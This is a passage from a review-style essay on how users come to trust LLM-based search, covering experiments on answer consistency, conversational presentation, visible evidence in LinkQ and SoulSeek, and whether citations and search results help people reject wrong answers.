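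Even an error rate of 14% is hard to detect from personal experience. If errors fall at random, 47% of people who ask five questions will get five correct answers (0.86^5). An average also doesn't show how bad the worst answers are. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, found that models were generally accurate about government information but gave some badly wrong answers. Most users will never see one of these answers, and those who do may have no reason to doubt it.

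*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which AI search engines named the wrong news source 60% of the time. Because the test covered 2025 products, its error rate is weak evidence about the products people use now.

### Do people trust a more accurate system more?

Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, tested whether users' ratings follow accuracy. They asked 112 people without flying experience nine questions about a 406-page flight manual. Participants could read the manual, ask a RAG assistant, or do both, and they earned a bonus for correct answers. The assistant searched the manual the same way for everyone and showed the passages it had used. Only the model that wrote the answers varied. Each participant had a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters.

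Participants used the assistant for 91% of their answers and relied on it alone for 66%. With every model, they did better than the assistant did when given only the original question. Participants often pasted in the question first, and if that failed they split it into parts or added context from the manual.

The study has no trust questionnaire. The closest item is a rating, from 1 to 5, of whether participants could rely on the assistant.

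| | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | Lowest | Higher | Not significantly different from 8 billion |
| "I can rely on the AI assistant" | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| "The AI assistant was good enough to assist me" | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| "The AI assistant has no clue of what it is doing" | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Users' reliability ratings did not correspond to how many answers they got right. People with the smallest model got the fewest answers right but did not rate it significantly less reliable than other users rated theirs. The only significant difference in reliability ratings was between the two larger models, whose users answered about equally well.

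That difference may still have been justified. When the assistants worked alone, the largest model did better than the middle one, and users closed the gap by asking better questions. People who had to do this to get a correct answer from the middle model had reason to find it less reliable. The ratings for the smallest model are harder to justify. Nobody told participants which answers were correct, and each person saw only one model, so they had little to compare it with. The experiment therefore shows how people rate a system without feedback, as is usual in search.

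Users can miss an error even when the evidence is on the screen. In a study by Froma and colleagues, one question asked how long it takes to turn a plane around at the standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full 360-degree circle instead of the 180 degrees needed to turn around. Participants often copied this figure even when the text in front of them mentioned 360 degrees. The answer was true and came from the right part of the manual, but it answered a different question. The researchers attributed some of the difficulty to the ambiguity of "turning around".

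### When the same question gets different answers

An LLM usually picks each next word at random from a set of likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Chatbots normally show one answer, which hides this variation. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested what happens when people see it. They showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one answer from GPT-4, ten answers to the same question, and ten more with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. Half of the participants saw the sets of ten first, and the rest saw the single answer first. Each person worked on one question throughout: who invented the lightbulb, a logic puzzle, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how to keep a healthy work-life balance.

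Participants filled in Madsen and Gregor's trust scale after each version. Their scores did not differ significantly between the one-answer and ten-answer versions. With 19 people, the experiment could have missed any effect that wasn't large, and opposing reactions may have cancelled out.

In interviews, several participants treated agreement between the answers as a sign of accuracy. One who saw the same main answer about the planets each time said, "I wouldn't even check Google." Participants interpreted inconsistent answers in different ways. On the logic puzzle, one concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked about the lightbulb, thought that the differing answers showed how much it knew. One person trusted the system more when it gave several answers about work-life balance, because there was always something to approve of.

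The logic puzzle shows the danger of trusting the majority answer. Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers. Both have brothers, so Clarissa is the one with an elder brother. Yet eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce began by naming Keira. One of those eight then concluded that it was Clarissa, the kind of contradiction within one explanation that Kim and colleagues tested in 2025.

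Whether agreement is good evidence depends on why a system makes errors. Suppose it answers correctly with probability a, each run is independent of the others, and two wrong answers match with probability w. When two runs agree, the chance that they are right is:

a² / (a² + (1 − a)²w)

If a system answers 80% of questions correctly and its wrong answers match one time in ten, an answer that two independent runs agree on has a 99% chance of being right. Even if all wrong answers are the same, the chance is 94%. But these figures don't hold when the runs share a cause of error. If a system gets 20% of questions wrong because its search always misses the same passage, it will give the same wrong answer every time, and ten matching answers are no more likely to be right than one.

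Retrieval errors often recur when a question is repeated, because the same query normally returns the same passages. Repeating a question to a simple RAG system therefore mostly tests how consistently the LLM writes the answer, but most of the errors in Leung and colleagues' tests occurred before that step. Retrieval may vary more in systems where an LLM writes the search queries.

Two studies of searching for research data seem to disagree about whether LLMs give consistent results. In *From keywords to semantics*, Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 27 people who use such data, including doctoral students, academics and local government researchers. Participants said that inconsistent answers made LLMs harder to trust, that they would double-check anything an LLM found, and that they would use one only to confirm what they had found with other tools. When Green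 and colleagues entered "retail" into their own LLM-based tool five times, however, it returned the same results each time.

The focus groups took place in December 2024, when there were no LLM tools made for finding datasets, so participants had to imagine one. Halstead and colleagues think participants probably had general chatbots in mind, which write a new answer each time. Green and colleagues' tool returned a ranked list instead. It gave consistent results in their test, which covered a single word, but for the median term it left out nearly half of the keyword search's results.

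Small changes to the query altered the results. The correct spelling "retail" returned 41 datasets, while "retal" returned 15 and "reetail" 244. Asking which retail centres have the highest footfall returned 124 datasets, while asking which attract the most visitors returned 67. The keyword search found nothing for any of the misspellings, so the new tool was still more useful to people who mistype. However, users who see one stable list may not realise how much it depends on their wording.

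One focus group participant's partial solution was to ask several times in slightly different words and see which results kept coming up. Different wording can bring up datasets that the first query missed, so results that appear only once deserve as much attention as recurring ones. The participant would also "double check it and verify anything that came back", which guards against invented datasets but not missing ones.

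### Trust after an error

Users who notice an error often keep their trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from ChatGPT. Of the respondents, 49% said such errors had not changed their trust, 20% said their trust had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot.

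Users who expect errors can reasonably keep the same trust in a system after seeing one, and most participants already knew that LLMs invent facts. But only about two thirds said they had come across such an error themselves, so others may have kept their trust because they had not noticed any. At least two people seem to have lost trust when they saw the survey's example. One of them wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure, although only their knowledge of the errors had changed.

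Some participants adjusted their trust to the stakes. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but trusted it only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Ryser and colleagues see this as calibrated trust. However, higher stakes make checking more valuable without making an LLM less accurate. The survey also did not measure the accuracy of the answers, so it cannot show whether anyone's trust matched the system's performance.

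Participants may have overstated how often they checked answers. While 38% said they always verified them, Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy EY in which only 27% of users in Germany did so. Some participants who claimed to check everything also admitted to using LLM-written summaries uncritically.

Because Ryser and colleagues asked people only once, they could not observe whether trust recovers, and they call for studies that follow users over time. Interviews give some idea of how it might. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 University of Edinburgh students and interviewed four. One had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information but stopped trusting it for complex tasks after finding that its references did not exist. He still used it to correct grammar. Another trusted it more over time because the answers he checked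 were "accurate or close enough", but still not enough to use it for important work.

In the survey, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than the others did (3.43 against 2.85 out of 5). Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust ChatGPT may use it more. Even if use builds trust, that trust may not become more accurate, because people who keep using a system without checking it count every unnoticed error as a success. They may regain trust after a bad experience for this reason alone. People who stop using the system learn nothing more about it. A few of Ryser and colleagues' participants cut back their use, including one who returned to ordinary Google searches.

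Trust that was accurate can also become outdated as the systems change. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months. For instance, most of the models wrongly identified an AI-generated image of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept repeating the error. A user who caught a mistake on the first day would have had to ask again to find out whether the chatbot had corrected it.

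## Tangibility: what users can see and inspect

Users miss many of a search system's errors, so its appearance can also shape their trust. Glikson and Woolley's review covers appearance under tangibility, or how concrete a system seems, and compares three forms of AI. Robots have a body. Virtual agents, such as chatbots, have an identity on a screen or in a voice, often with a name or a face. Embedded AI works inside another product, such as a search engine, and users may not know it is there.

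People tended to trust robots little at first and more with experience, whereas their trust in virtual agents and embedded AI commonly started high and fell. Some of the underlying studies counted liking, attraction or a general opinion of AI as trust, so this pattern does not describe cognitive trust alone.

An AI summary above a list of links resembles embedded AI, and a chatbot that searches the web resembles a virtual agent. If the review's pattern holds, trust in both should start high and fall, at least among users who notice errors. But *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that people's trust in automation rose after they used a chatbot whose personality they could configure. The researchers attribute part of the rise to the chatbot's emotional appeal and warn that human-like features also foster misplaced trust.

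The larger difficulty is that a search system has no body. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that the "invisibility" of text chat makes people trust it more, because they feel comfortable and safe. It also argues that trust in chatbots often forms faster than trust in factory automation, and is higher and less calibrated. In *Botson*, Abu-raddaha (2026) built a cheap LLM-driven robot for studying how a body affects trust, but few people will search through a robot.

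An account of search must therefore either leave out tangibility or find a counterpart for it in software. One candidate is a visible agent that users can relate to, with a name, an avatar or a conversational manner. The other is concrete evidence that users can check, meaning the passage, image, database record or query behind a result. A system can have either without the other. For example, a chatbot can have a name and a face but show no evidence.

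### A visible agent

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, tested whether presenting the same information in a conversational format changes how credible people find it. Across two experiments, 1,222 participants received short general-knowledge texts in one of three forms: a video of a chatbot typing out the text, a voice assistant reading it aloud, or a static encyclopedia page. Half of each participant's texts were accurate, and the other half contained factual errors or internal contradictions.

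People felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being when they watched the chatbot (3.72 out of 7 in the first experiment) or listened to the voice (3.41) than when they read the page (2.49). Those who felt this more also found the information more credible. In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate texts from flawed ones when they heard them than when they read the page. They were also worse at this when they watched the chatbot, but the difference was significant only in the second experiment (p = 0.029, compared with p = 0.212 in the first). Removing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia for some participants in the second experiment made no difference. Participants only watched or listened, so the experiments do not measure the effect of a real exchange.

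A conversational format can make information seem more credible even without an AI agent. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland four health texts. Each person saw all four in the same format, which was an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Two of the texts were false. One promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants could generally tell true texts from false ones, but they rated the false ones as more credible in both the ChatGPT and forum versions than in the article. The researchers included the forum to separate the effect of a conversational format from that of an AI source, though readers may also have trusted the forum because it seemed to contain other people's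 experience.

A more human-like agent does not necessarily seem more competent. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, raising a chatbot's warmth from the lowest to the highest level made it seem more human by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale. Raising its competence increased trust far more than raising its warmth did, but had no significant effect on how human it seemed. According to *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a feeling of social presence, the usual explanation for why human-like design raises trust, accounts for emotional trust but not cognitive trust.

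Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, divided trust into three parts: whether an assistant seems able, principled and attentive to the user's interests. They showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion from the site with an AI assistant beside it. For some, the assistant only summarised the post. For others, it also provided topic tags and fact-checking. Half of each group also saw a short panel headed "Why this analysis". People who saw all three functions recognised that the assistant could do more, but neither the extra functions nor the panel reliably made it seem more intelligent or raised any part of trust.

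After accounting for how intelligent the assistant seemed, Mao and colleagues found that participants who saw it as more human-like also rated it as more attentive to their interests, but not reliably as more able or principled. This is only a correlation, but if a persona does make an assistant seem more attentive, it strengthens users' trust in its goodwill, which software does not have.

For cognitive trust, a visible agent is therefore a poor equivalent of tangibility. It seems to mainly affect emotional trust, and a conversational form can make errors harder to notice.

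### Concrete evidence in LinkQ

In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) built and tested LinkQ, which displays the evidence behind its answers. LinkQ searches a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as entities and the relations between them. When a user asks where the 2019 Wimbledon men's champion was born, LinkQ's LLM finds the relevant entries, writes a query that connects them and, after the user runs it, summarises the results. The answer therefore comes from the database, but the LLM can query the wrong entry or relation.

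The interface shows each stage, and a diagram at the top highlights the step in progress. Users can read the query, with comments from the LLM, and see it as a graph. A table lists the query's entities and relations with short descriptions, so users can check, for example, that "Poseidon" means the film. The results appear in a table with links to the database entries. Warning icons mark where the LLM may have invented something.

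The 14 participants all worked in AI and data science, mainly on cybersecurity. Eight rated themselves as experts on knowledge graphs, 11 as experts on LLMs, and three had helped with LinkQ's early design. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they thought aloud while using LinkQ with Wikidata, a general knowledge graph, and BRON, a cybersecurity one. Li and colleagues gave them questions with a right answer, including several that LinkQ usually got wrong, and open tasks, such as preparing a report on what recent winners of the Academy Award for Best Picture had in common. The researchers warned everyone that LinkQ made mistakes and demonstrated one.

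Participants who distrusted LLMs overwhelmingly found that LinkQ helped them trust its answers, because they knew the data came from the knowledge graph. "I would never trust this answer from ChatGPT", one said of a LinkQ answer, explaining that LinkQ did not draw it from its training or build it from the probability of words. Another described watching LinkQ find the entry for Wimbledon 2019 and then build the query. This trust had some basis, since in a separate test of 120 questions, LinkQ answered 93 correctly, against 33 for GPT-4 alone. But LinkQ still got more than one in five wrong, and it was right only 54% of the time on questions that required it to combine several conditions.

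Seven participants checked answers by following links to the database entries. For the Wimbledon question, they opened the page for Novak Djokovic, confirmed that he had won in 2019 and looked up his birthplace. They were less confident in answers they could not check this way. Five looked up related facts, for instance by asking for the full cast of *Poseidon* to see whether the singer Fergie was in it. Four accepted answers without checking, more often with BRON, which most of them did not know.

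The display also led people to trust wrong answers. When LinkQ named *Gladiator* as the Best Picture winner of 2023, one participant remembered that the film was old but suggested that the recent sequel might explain it. When LinkQ wrongly found no vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, another reasoned that a well-supported browser probably had none. In that case there was no record to inspect, and the empty result looked like evidence that Chrome had no vulnerabilities. The warning icons did not prevent such mistakes.

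Li and colleagues think the step-by-step diagram, the participants' favourite feature, contributed most to overtrust. Participants tended to believe that the LLM was performing each task correctly because they could watch it move from one stage to the next. But the diagram shows only that a step took place, and it looks much the same whether LinkQ has picked the right entry or the wrong one.

The query is better evidence, but only for people who can read it. Participants with little experience of knowledge graphs almost never looked at the query before running it, and one would have preferred just an answer with a link to its source. Experts did study it, and if it matched the query they expected, they generally believed the answer, sometimes wrongly. Before running the query, one expert was certain that the answer would be correct.

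The study had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that people would have trusted LinkQ as much if they had been told only that it queries Wikidata, without seeing the display. It does show that visible evidence can reassure people who have good tools for checking and have been clearly warned that they will need them.

### Social cues in SoulSeek

Users can also inspect evidence about the people behind a source. A recipe or travel tip on social media comes with social cues, such as the author's profile, follower count, likes and comments. LLM search tends to lose these cues when it merges many posts into one answer. In *SoulSeek*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restored them in a search tool for RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Ten users helped choose which cues to include in workshops.

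A SoulSeek user types a question and adds conditions about the sources, for example that a guide to Singapore should come from real travellers, not advertisers. An LLM extracts the cues from each post it finds, scores the post from 1 to 5 against the conditions and explains the score. The user can open the original post and mark whether they agree with the match. The system then writes a report that takes these corrections into account.

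Shu and colleagues recruited another 20 active RedNote users and gave half of them SoulSeek and half a version without social cues. Each participant searched for two things they wanted to know. The group with the cues gave higher ratings (out of 5) on every measure, including whether the results were "authentic and reliable".

| | Without social cues | With social cues |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.50 | 4.55 |
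| Usefulness | 2.75 | 3.85 |
| Control over the search | 2.60 | 4.20 |

The p-value for trustworthiness was 0.0002. Ten whole-number ratings cannot average 4.55, so each person probably rated both searches, and the test may have treated 20 ratings as if they came from 20 people. Counting each pair as one rating would still give a p-value of roughly 0.005, so the difference in trust is unlikely to be due to chance.

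The experiment cannot show how much of the extra trust came from the cues themselves, because participants who had them could also set conditions, read explanations of the matches and reject matches they disagreed with. One participant said that an explanation that made sense "helped me build trust in the results". Others trusted posts by people like themselves. For example, a computer science student looking for job advice trusted posts by other computer science students.

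Shu and colleagues did not check the results for accuracy, so it is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. The cues can help users filter out advertising, and one participant had noticed that many genuine users have very few followers. But the LLM sometimes misinterpreted the cues, labelling a local weekend trip between two neighbouring places as a tourist guide and excluding a good post because of a single comment. Trusting ordinary people's experience is also risky, as the forum posts about urine therapy showed.

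### A separate factor or a form of transparency?

LinkQ's query shows how the system found a result, and its links show where the facts came from. Both fit the definition of transparency, as do citations. Li and colleagues attribute the overtrust to "visual transparency". SoulSeek's cues describe the sources, and its explanations describe the matching. If all concrete evidence also counts as transparency, treating tangibility as a separate factor yields no new predictions.

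Tangibility is arguably a separate factor from transparency because a system can provide either one without the other. Telling users that an answer came from Wikidata is transparent, but they have nothing to examine unless the system also gives them something like a link to the entry for Novak Djokovic. LinkQ's step-by-step diagram is likewise transparent about the process but doesn't help users check the answer. An image search that returns photographs with no explanation is not transparent about how it chose them, yet users can look at every one.

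However, concreteness does not consistently raise or lower trust. PaperTrail, which marked claims that an LLM had left out or could not support, lowered trust, while LinkQ's users said that its display of a process that appeared to be running smoothly raised theirs. What a display reveals about possible errors may matter more than how concrete it is.

There is very little direct evidence on tangibility. The LinkQ study had 14 specialists but no comparison system, and the SoulSeek study had 20 users test several features at once. Neither study varied how concrete the evidence was while keeping the information the same. Until a study does, it makes more sense to treat concrete evidence as the part of transparency that users can check for themselves. A direct test would give one group a sentence naming the source of each answer and another group the record itself, and would include some wrong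 answers that users could detect from the record. If the second group accepted fewer of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the correct ones, that would be a reason to treat tangibility as separate from transparency.

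## Source transparency: what citations do to trust

Citations are the evidence that LLM search systems most often give users to check. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit that put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, found citations in 91.2% of the answers, and those answers had an average of nine each. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found that the number varied by product, with an average of 6.9 per answer for ChatGPT, 12.1 for Google's AI Overviews and 16.4 for the AI search engine Perplexity.

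People who open a citation can compare the answer with its source, which should bring their trust closer to what the answer deserves. But those who don't open it may still take it as a sign of quality and trust the answer more, whether or not it is correct. To find out which happens, researchers have varied either the quality of the citations or the correctness of the answers.

### Valid and random citations

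Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and asked each to type ten questions of their choice into a search box. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. About a third of participants saw no citations, a third saw one per answer and a third saw five.

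The software produced citations by searching Google for GPT-4's finished answer and attaching the top results. Unlike in RAG, the sources therefore had no influence on the answer. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and its web address showed only when the mouse was over it.

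Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, and Ding and colleagues suggest that a single well-chosen citation may be enough to reassure people. Many current products show more than five, which the experiment did not test.

The results for random citations are less clear. After adjustment for age, politics and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a rough calculation from their published figures suggests that the 0.13 gain could easily be due to chance. They also analysed the 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes all these differences look more certain than they are.

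It is also unclear why random citations did worse than valid ones, since the two looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them. Participants did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%), too few to explain the whole gap. The researchers looked for a drop in trust in later answers after people found an irrelevant address, and did not find one. The 87 people with random citations may have been harsher raters than the 110 with valid ones.

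Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Trust in checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, no better than for answers without citations (7.73; p = 0.38), so citations did not raise trust once people had checked them and found them irrelevant. Ding and colleagues take the link between checking and lower trust as support for the anti-monitoring view, in which people check what they distrust. Their data fit that view, but seeing an irrelevant citation could also have lowered trust.

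Eighty-three people checked at least one citation, including 58% of the group with five citations and 25% of the group with one, although having more citation numbers on the screen also makes it more likely that the mouse will pass over one by accident. Checking a citation showed only an address, so 9.77% probably overestimates how often people read a source.

Participants also chose their own questions and may have known some of the answers. This might explain why trust was high even without citations and why they trusted answers to factual questions 0.37 points more than other answers.

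### The same text with and without references

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults the text that Google's AI had written for nine searches. They ran the experiment in March and April 2024, giving everyone the same answers but varying how the answers looked. Five of the searches were policy questions, such as "Will increased gun control lead to more or less crime?" The others concerned inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and climate change.

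One group saw the text as a plain AI answer. Another saw it in the format of an ordinary Google result and learned that AI had not created it. Each of the remaining four groups saw the AI answer with one addition:

- References were clickable links to sources.
- Uncertainty highlighting marked statements in green if Google had found similar content on the web, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none.
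- Social feedback was a sentence giving the percentage of users who had found AI information on the topic helpful.
- The explanation was a short text, shown before the answers, on how Google's AI search works and its strengths and weaknesses.

Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the rating for bias and averaged all five to get a trust score. The five ratings were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was above 0.87 for every search). Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

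The table shows how each group's ratings differed from those for the plain AI answer. To check whether the differences were due to chance, Li and Aral repeatedly reassigned participants to groups at random in the data. An asterisk marks the differences that remained significant (p below 0.05).

| Version | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14* |
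| References | +0.09* | +0.12* |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.16* | −0.18* |
| Social feedback | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but their evidence is weak because the difference in trust was not statistically significant in the reassignment test (p = 0.27). The AI label did make people less willing to share the text.

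References raised trust, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. To test whether the quality of the references mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in each of seven answers, using a broken link in five and a working link to an irrelevant page in two. Trust in these answers was only 0.02 points lower, which was not a significant difference, and they conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid.

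However, the researchers changed only one link per answer, so the result does not cover answers whose references are all bad. The estimate for broken links is fairly precise, but the margin of error for irrelevant links is larger than the entire gain from adding references, so the experiment cannot show whether irrelevant links do harm.

The strongest evidence that references can raise trust undeservedly is an answer that Li and Aral had to leave out of this comparison. For the search on government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI recommended higher government spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation. One of its sources was titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", which was a clue to the mistake for anyone who read it. References still significantly raised trust in this answer, though they did so for only three of the nine searches.

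Participants who saw references spent six seconds longer on each page, mostly on the first three answers they saw, and made 0.33 more clicks. The software counted every click, including those for entering ratings, so participants probably opened a link for at most a third of the answers. Participants looked at the first answer longest, so Li and Aral also tested whether a bad link in that answer lowered trust in it, and found no sign that it did.

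The effect of highlighting depended on the colours. Trust was 0.34 points lower when participants saw only orange than when they saw both colours. Li and Aral report that both versions lowered trust, but the average drop was only 0.16. If participants saw only orange in between a third and a half of the answers, the version with both colours lowered trust by at most about 0.04. Orange marked claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence, so some loss of trust was deserved.

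Social feedback had no effect on average because positive and negative ratings cancelled out. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the percentage shown was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. The software drew these percentages at random, so participants were adjusting their trust in response to uninformative numbers.

The explanation had no average effect on trust either, though it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The text stated that checking against high-quality web pages greatly reduces invented facts, and it listed limitations. Like any general description of a system, it did not help people tell a good answer from a bad one.

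### Sources beside correct and wrong answers

Neither experiment tested whether citations help people reject wrong answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT and noted what made them rely on it. In the main experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the true share is about half). Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered it correctly.

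Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Each participant saw all four formats, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers had ChatGPT write explanations justifying either the correct or the wrong answer. The links came from Perplexity, and all were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
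|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' own accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave only its answer, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than correct ones, because the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible for the questions chosen. Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they lowered both under-reliance and over-reliance.

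Even with sources, participants did little better than chance, and they agreed with more than two thirds of the wrong answers. They were also more confident with sources, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although participants got only 31.8% of these questions right.

The best version depends on how often the system is right. If it is right in a share p of cases, people who see only sources answer correctly in 0.734p + 0.318(1 − p) of cases, and people who see both sources and explanations do so in 0.799p + 0.231(1 − p). Showing both is better once p exceeds about 57%, because explanations make people accept more correct answers. Most search systems are more accurate than that on simple factual questions. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate system the same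 way, which Kim and colleagues did not test. It also counts all mistakes as equally bad.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For the question about Brazil, Theta said yes and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

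Participants opened at least one link for 25.8% of the answers that included links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no links. The people who opened links may already have been more careful. One participant wrote, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer."

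### Why good sources helped and bad ones did no harm

Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced over-reliance, whereas Li and Aral found that even bad references raised trust. The experiments differed in several ways, so both findings can be true.

People who opened a link in Kim and colleagues' experiment could find the right answer, but the bad links in Li and Aral's experiment led nowhere or to irrelevant pages. A broken link looks the same as a working one until someone opens it, so it can raise the trust of everyone who doesn't. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or broken links might make an answer look more trustworthy.

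Li and Aral used the same answer text throughout, and they identified factual problems in only two of the nine answers. For the other seven, a good reference would mostly have confirmed what people had read, so it would have been appropriate for them to trust the answer more. The experiment shows that people do not trust an answer less because of a bad link, but it included too few wrong answers to show whether good links help people reject them.

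Li and Aral asked participants to rate answers, whereas Kim and colleagues asked them to choose one. Kim and colleagues also collected ratings, which look more like Li and Aral's results. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' average rating of how well Theta had justified it from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but their agreement with the same answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, they might have concluded that sources make wrong answers more convincing.

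This comparison is the most useful of the four because it comes from a single experiment with the same people, links and questions. It suggests that people approve of an answer for having sources even when some of them then reject it. Ratings and reliance can therefore move in opposite directions. They may also have diverged in PaperTrail, where trust fell but editing did not change.

A source can settle in about a minute how many people live in Brazil, but not whether gun control reduces crime, since researchers disagree and a single page may present one side. In Li and Aral's study, references raised trust in answers about police oversight, inflation and jobs replaced by AI, but not in those about gun control, immigration, taxes or healthcare, perhaps because people already had firm opinions on those topics. For questions that depend on values, naming a source instead tells users whose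 view they are reading.

Even the encouraging result from Kim and colleagues may not carry over to RAG. Theta's sources were independent of its answers, so they could contradict wrong answers. In RAG, the system writes the answer from the sources, so the two can share an error. If the search retrieves an outdated page, the answer will repeat the outdated information and the citation will support it. The same goes for omissions, like the one in the typhoon answer. Citations should help more when the model misreads a good source, but that kind of error was less common in Leung and colleagues' tests.

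None of the three experiments combined wrong answers with sources that appear to support them. A study that did so, and recorded both which answers people accepted and how they rated them, would better test citations in real search systems.

### Search results as a second opinion

One way to avoid shared errors is to search for the question separately and show those results. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with 560 US adults in *Catch Me if You Search*. Each person read nine LLM answers, of which three were correct, three had a minor error and three had a major one. For example, the correct answer to what happens if you swallow gum was that it usually passes through the body undigested. The version with a minor error added that gum can often block the intestines, and the one with a major error claimed that it tickles the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

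A control group saw only the answers. The "static" group also saw a picture of the top three Google results for each question. The "dynamic" group had to run the search themselves, using either the researchers' pre-entered query or their own, and upload a screenshot of the results. In both groups, about 91% of the results contained at least one correct answer. Participants then rated the accuracy of the LLM's answer from 1 to 5.

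| Average accuracy rating | Correct answer | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Static results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Dynamic results | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Static and dynamic search results lowered participants' ratings of wrong answers by similar amounts, but only dynamic results, which let participants search for themselves, raised their ratings of correct answers. Without search results, participants rated correct answers 0.32 points higher than answers with a minor error. This gap grew to 0.62 points with static results and 0.74 with dynamic ones, so participants distinguished better between good and bad answers when they had search results.

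Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI system provides evidence for its own answer but believe evidence against it. If so, people in the static group would have believed the results only when they contradicted the LLM. People who searched for themselves may have felt more in control, and they were more confident in their ratings of correct answers (4.32 out of 5, against 4.09 with static results and 3.91 with none). The quality of the results is unlikely to explain the difference between the search and static groups, since it was almost the same in both.

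Search results also lowered participants' opinion of the LLM. Their average rating across competence, reliability, likability, helpfulness and willingness to use it again fell from 3.55 without results to 3.34 with static results and 3.33 with dynamic results. The researchers call this a dilemma for developers, because a feature that helps users find errors makes them like the product less. But two thirds of the answers were wrong, so the lower opinion was more accurate, and an interface that helps users calibrate their trust in a poor system should lower their ratings.

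The experiment made checking much easier, or harder to skip, than it normally is. The static group saw the results without clicking, and the dynamic group had to search before continuing. The experiment therefore shows what people can do with good evidence once they have it, but not how many would look for it themselves.

### Why academics struggle to verify sources

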